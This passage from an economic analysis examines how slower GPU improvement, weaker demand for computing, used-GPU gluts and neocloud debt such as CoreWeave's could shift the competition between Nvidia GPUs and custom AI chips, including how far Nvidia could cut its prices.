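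Stable models would also weaken Nvidia's software advantage. If the company in the earlier example had to move and check its models only once in five years, instead of every year, the smallest annual computing bill that would justify moving would fall from $10 million to $2 million. At the $11 an hour that Google pays per GPU, $2 million rents about 20 GPUs for a year.

### If GPUs improve more slowly

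Dylan Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks* that Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its GPUs every two years while raising the price by 50 to 100 per cent. Performance per dollar therefore rises by 22 to 63 per cent a year. A slower pace would give each custom design more time to pay for itself.

The earlier custom chip that matches the best GPU's speed when it arrives saves $22,000 per chip at first, but this saving shrinks to nothing as GPUs improve. If the company orders at a steady rate until then, it saves about $10,000 per chip on average, so it needs about 98,000 chips to recover a design cost of $1 billion. The pace of improvement doesn't change that number, but slower improvement gives the company more time to order that many chips.

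| Annual improvement of GPUs | How long the chip is worth ordering | Chips needed, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 8 months | 149,000 |
| 60% | about 1 year | 101,000 |
| 25% | about 2 years | 48,000 |
| 10% | nearly 5 years | 21,000 |

If improvement slowed from 60 to 10 per cent a year, a company with a fifth of the demand could afford its own design.

Slower improvement would also shrink the market for replacements. Owners who keep their chips for four years replace a quarter of them each year, but if new chips were hardly better and owners kept the old ones for eight years, they would replace only an eighth. Custom chip programmes would have more time to reach their break-even volume, but they would get fewer replacement orders each year.

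### If demand grows more slowly

Chip sales depend on how fast demand for computing grows as well as how large it is. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing, replaces 10 a year and needs 50 per cent more each year. Chip makers sell 60 units. If growth in demand falls to 10 per cent, they sell 20, a drop of two-thirds, even though people are using more AI than before. Meanwhile, factories are still delivering chips that customers ordered when growth was faster.

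The shortage would then end, and buyers could compare costs again. Rental prices would probably fall first, because the owner of an idle GPU can cut its price overnight. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis measure of short-term rents, which fell by about 57 per cent for the H100 between late 2023 and October 2025. AI was spreading quickly throughout that period, so rents can more than halve simply because supply catches up.

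In 2026 GPU rents rose instead. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn in early September, up 22 per cent in a month. The neocloud Nebius raised its hourly prices for four kinds of GPU by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). Price movements were mixed in late November, when EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the two Blackwell GPUs at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour respectively.

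Measures of H100 rental prices are rough. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That gap is larger than the rise in September, so a downturn could begin some time before the published figures showed it.

### Used GPUs as competitors

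GPU rents could fall well below the cost of ownership. An H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, but its owner has already spent most of that. If electricity and upkeep come to $0.40, the owner is better off renting the chip out at $0.50 than leaving it idle. Old GPUs can therefore stay on the market at rents too low to justify buying them new, which limits what anyone should pay for a new chip.

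On Ornn in September, a B200 rented for about twice as much as an H100. Suppose a new GPU earns twice the rent of a used one, stays busy for five years and has $20,000 of other lifetime costs. Suppose also that a custom chip has the same other costs, does 80 per cent of the new GPU's work and earns 80 per cent of its rent.

| Hourly rent of a used GPU | Most a buyer should pay for a new GPU | Most a buyer should pay for a custom chip |
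|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $67,600 | $50,100 |
| $0.70 | $41,300 | $29,100 |
| $0.50 | $23,800 | $15,000 |

In the earlier examples, a GPU sold for $40,000 and a custom chip for $18,000. At a used rent of $0.70, the GPU barely pays for itself, while the custom chip leaves its owner with a surplus of $11,100. At $0.50, neither chip is worth its price. But a GPU costs Nvidia only $12,000 to make in this example, so Nvidia could cut its price to $23,800 and still keep a margin of about 50 per cent. A mild glut would therefore favour the cheaper custom chip. In a severe glut, the outcome would depend on which supplier was willing to give up more profit.

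### How long a GPU keeps its value

Companies depreciate a GPU, spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. A $40,000 GPU costs $6,667 a year over six years, but $13,333 a year over three. In 2025 the short seller Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by assuming too long a life for their GPUs. According to Dylan Patel, Burry thinks a GPU lasts three years or less. The evidence from 2026 is against Burry, since rents for the H100, which went on sale in 2022, have been rising.

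Better GPUs lower the value of an old GPU, while better models, Dylan Patel argues, raise it. If models stopped improving but GPUs did not, only the first effect would remain, and Burry's figure of three years would look more reasonable.

Neoclouds could hardly afford such a short GPU life. *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (中财网, 2026), which summarises brokerage research, reports that depreciation takes about 50 per cent of their revenue and interest another 20 per cent. If they cut the assumed life of their GPUs by a third, depreciation would rise to about 75 per cent of revenue, leaving about 5 per cent for electricity, staff and everything else. Depreciation is not a cash payment, so this change alone would not bankrupt them, but it would give lenders reason to doubt the value of the GPUs that secure their loans.

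### Neocloud debt in a downturn

Long contracts would protect the larger neoclouds at first. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, about nine years' worth at that quarter's rate. Neoclouds that sell computing at short notice have less protection. According to research in 中财网, their projects stop covering the cost of capital if prices fall by more than 15 per cent. The H100's rental price rose by more than that in a single month, so a fall of the same size is plausible.

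Customer contracts can also end before the loans they support. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). The loan covers 70 per cent of the cost of the GPUs (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*).

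A neocloud that borrows $28,000 to buy a $40,000 GPU and repays the loan evenly over five years still owes $11,200 if its customer leaves after three. To repay that in the remaining two years, it needs $0.64 for every hour. Other costs add $0.46 and interest at 10 per cent adds about $0.06, for a total of $1.16. The $2.74 an hour that customers were paying for an H100 in October would cover this. But at the $1 or $0.70 that Dylan Patel would have expected without a shortage, the neocloud could not repay the loan from this GPU's income.

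CoreWeave has little profit to absorb such a loss. Dina reports that in the September quarter the company paid $846 million in interest on about $46.9 billion of debt, four times its operating income of $207 million. In October the yield on some of its bonds passed 16 per cent. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported that insuring its debt cost about 10 per cent of the insured amount per year, which implied a nearly 63 per cent chance of default within five years.

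That probability depends on how much lenders expect to recover after a default. It fits the assumption that they would recover half their money. If they expected to recover nothing, the same price would imply a chance of only about 39 per cent. Insurers also charge extra for taking the risk, so the true chance is lower than the price implies.

CoreWeave could still borrow against its customer contracts. In November it was discussing such a loan at 7 to 7.5 per cent, about half the yield on its bonds. It also ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and it expected about $9 billion in advance payments from customers within three months, close to what it spends on equipment and buildings in a quarter. Cape Fear Advisors found the same pattern across the industry, with lenders charging 7 per cent when Meta's contract backed the debt and up to 15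 per cent when only CoreWeave did. In a slump, customers would have less reason to pay in advance, and CoreWeave would lose this money just as lenders became more cautious.

Interest rates in general were also rising. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported that a rate increase by the US Federal Reserve had drawn new attention to GPU loans. In October Elon Musk said that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from other businesses. His company SpaceX rents out GPUs and would benefit if weaker competitors failed. These strains on credit appeared while GPUs were scarce and rents were high, so neoclouds could run short of finance even before demand for computing weakens.

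### After a default

If a neocloud or a lab went bankrupt, its GPUs would stay on the market. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal that lets lenders take over xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs if the company defaults. They could then rent it to other AI companies until they recovered their money.

The next owner could charge less. If it bought a $40,000 GPU for $10,000 and used it for three more years, it would need $0.84 an hour to break even, with $0.38 covering the chip and $0.46 the running costs. The original owner needed $1.37 an hour over five years. Each default could therefore lower rents further and put more pressure on neoclouds that had paid full price.

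However, lenders might find the GPUs hard to use. McNulty reports that about 9 per cent of data-centre GPUs fail each year. At that rate, about 62 per cent would still work after five years if nobody repaired or replaced the failed ones. McNulty also argues that a cluster's value depends on the team that keeps it running. Feeley expects the sites and their power connections to be worth more than the GPUs.

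### Cancelled orders

A neocloud that cannot borrow has to order fewer chips. CoreWeave planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, about three times its expected revenue, so it could not fund that from its own income. Something similar happened briefly in the second half of 2025, when investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell, and Dylan Patel says cloud companies refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months, until it raised more money.

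Nvidia's forecasts in late 2026 show no comparable drop in orders. If such a drop halved the number of chips Nvidia sold, its $390 billion of commitments to suppliers would cover more than six years of production instead of more than three. Neoclouds might call on Nvidia's guarantees at the same time.

Custom chip programmes would lose volume too. A company that has already paid for a design has good reason to keep ordering the chips, as long as each costs less than the GPUs it replaces. The next generation is at greater risk. If a slump cut a company's expected need from 150,000 chips to 60,000, it would fall below the break-even volume of 100,000 in the earlier example, and buying GPUs would be cheaper.

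MBI Deep Dives thinks the TPU would be best protected if computing became abundant. Google needs it for search, YouTube, advertising, Gemini and Waymo's self-driving cars, and that work could pay for new designs even if outside demand disappeared. Trainium would be more exposed, because most of its contracted capacity is for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's Jalapeño might be even more exposed, since its planned volume depends on one lab's continued growth.

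### How far Nvidia could cut its prices

Nvidia could cut its prices substantially in response to cheaper competitors. Its gross margin was about 75 per cent in the October quarter, so it could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of about 50 per cent. The next table applies price cuts to Nvidia's reported results for that quarter, including $9.2 billion of operating expenses.

| Case | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | Operating profit, $ billion |
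|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 115.8 | 75% | 77.5 |
| Prices 30% lower | 81.1 | 64% | 42.7 |
| Prices 50% lower | 57.9 | 50% | 19.5 |
| Prices and volume both 50% lower | 29.0 | 50% | 5.2 |

If Nvidia halved its prices and sold the same number of chips, it would keep its share of the world's computing capacity but lose three-quarters of its operating profit. To earn the same gross profit as before, it would have to sell three times as many chips.

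Nvidia's room to cut prices is already narrowing. At the 71 to 72 per cent margin it forecasts for the next quarter, halving prices would leave a margin of about 43 per cent. The memory costs behind that forecast would probably fall in a slump, but Nvidia may not benefit much if its long-term supply contracts fix the price of memory.

A price cut on that scale would make it much harder for custom chips to save money. If the price of a GPU fell from $40,000 to $20,000, the share of the GPU's work that an $18,000 custom chip must do to save money would rise from 63 to 95 per cent. A $12,000 chip, about what Epoch AI estimates Google pays for an Ironwood TPU, would need to do only 80 per cent. Google could probably keep using custom chips, while a company with a smaller order and a more expensive chip might abandon them.

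But price cuts have costs beyond the lost revenue. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, apply an argument that the economist Ronald Coase made in 1972 about a monopolist that sells durable goods. A buyer who expects a lower price later may wait for it. Suppose a GPU is worth y to the buyer, the expected later price is x, and d is the fraction of the benefit that remains after waiting. Buying now at price p gives the buyer y − p, while waiting gives d(y − x). The most the seller can charge now is therefore

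p = dx + (1 − d)y

Suppose a GPU is worth $60,000 to a lab that expects to pay $20,000 later. In a shortage, the lab might lose 70 per cent of the benefit by waiting, because it would lose customers. With d at 0.3, it would pay up to $48,000 now. When computing is plentiful, it would lose little by waiting, and with d at 0.9 it would pay only $24,000. Litowitz and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's margin will fall as supply catches up and more used GPUs come on the market. If buyers expect a price cut, prices can fall before Nvidia announces one.

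Lower prices for new GPUs would also reduce the value of the GPUs that neoclouds, including some that Nvidia supports, have used as collateral for loans. Nvidia therefore has a reason to prefer private discounts or guarantees to general price cuts. Cape Fear Advisors mentions a proposed $3.1 billion loan that relies on a contract, not yet final, for Nvidia to cover unsold capacity. Such a guarantee costs Nvidia little while GPUs are scarce, but could cost it a lot in a slump, when it would be trying to protect its sales.

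### Fast or stalled progress, few or many buyers

The effect of a slowdown also depends on how many organisations choose hardware. In the following table, stalled progress means that models change little and demand no longer grows quickly.

| | Few organisations choose hardware | Many organisations choose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Programmable custom chips such as TPUs and Trainium gain share of capacity. GPU revenue can still grow, and Nvidia's margin holds while chips are scarce. | GPUs keep most of their share of capacity and revenue, and Nvidia keeps its margin. |
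| **Stalled progress** | The largest companies' custom chips gain share of capacity. Nvidia can limit its losses by cutting prices, but its revenue and margin fall. | GPUs, many of them used, keep most of the capacity, but Nvidia's revenue and margin fall. Narrow chips that anyone can buy may gain share. |

If progress stalled while AI had many buyers, the wide market would protect Nvidia from chips that companies design for themselves, but not from a more specialized chip that anyone can buy. Small buyers cannot afford to design their own chips, but another company can design one and sell it to all of them. Bitcoin miners moved from GPUs to ASICs this way. A start-up with a transformer-only chip could do the same for AI if the transformer stopped changing, though the gain over GPUs would be far smaller than in mining.

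The case of fast progress and few buyers is a more serious problem for the claim. A lab that designs both the model and the chip, as Google does, can predict much of what its models will need and can avoid changes that its hardware would handle badly. This weakens the argument that rapid change protects GPUs, which assumes that chip designers cannot predict those needs. If the lab can foresee or avoid half of the disruptive changes in the earlier calculation, a chip's expected time on target rises from 42 to 64 per cent.

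Such a lab may also gain the most from specialised hardware. Dylan Patel argued to Sequoia that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold improvements into a hundredfold one. A hundredfold improvement takes about seven doublings. Fast progress also brings the lab more customers, whose payments help it reach the volume a custom chip needs.

Joint design can favour Nvidia as well. MBI Deep Dives quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who argues that models are becoming harder to move between chips as labs tune them for cheap inference on particular systems. Baker thinks most very large models with many experts will run best on Nvidia's GB300 because of its switched network. If so, a few labs could dominate AI and still depend on GPUs, because they had designed their models for those chips. Baker considers Google and Anthropic exceptions, since their engineers can work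 on models, chips and networks together.

The 2026 market most closely resembles one with fast progress and few buyers. Custom chips and Nvidia's sales are both growing quickly, partly because computing is scarce. If supply caught up while progress stayed fast, Nvidia could sell more GPUs every year and still have to charge its largest customers much less for them.
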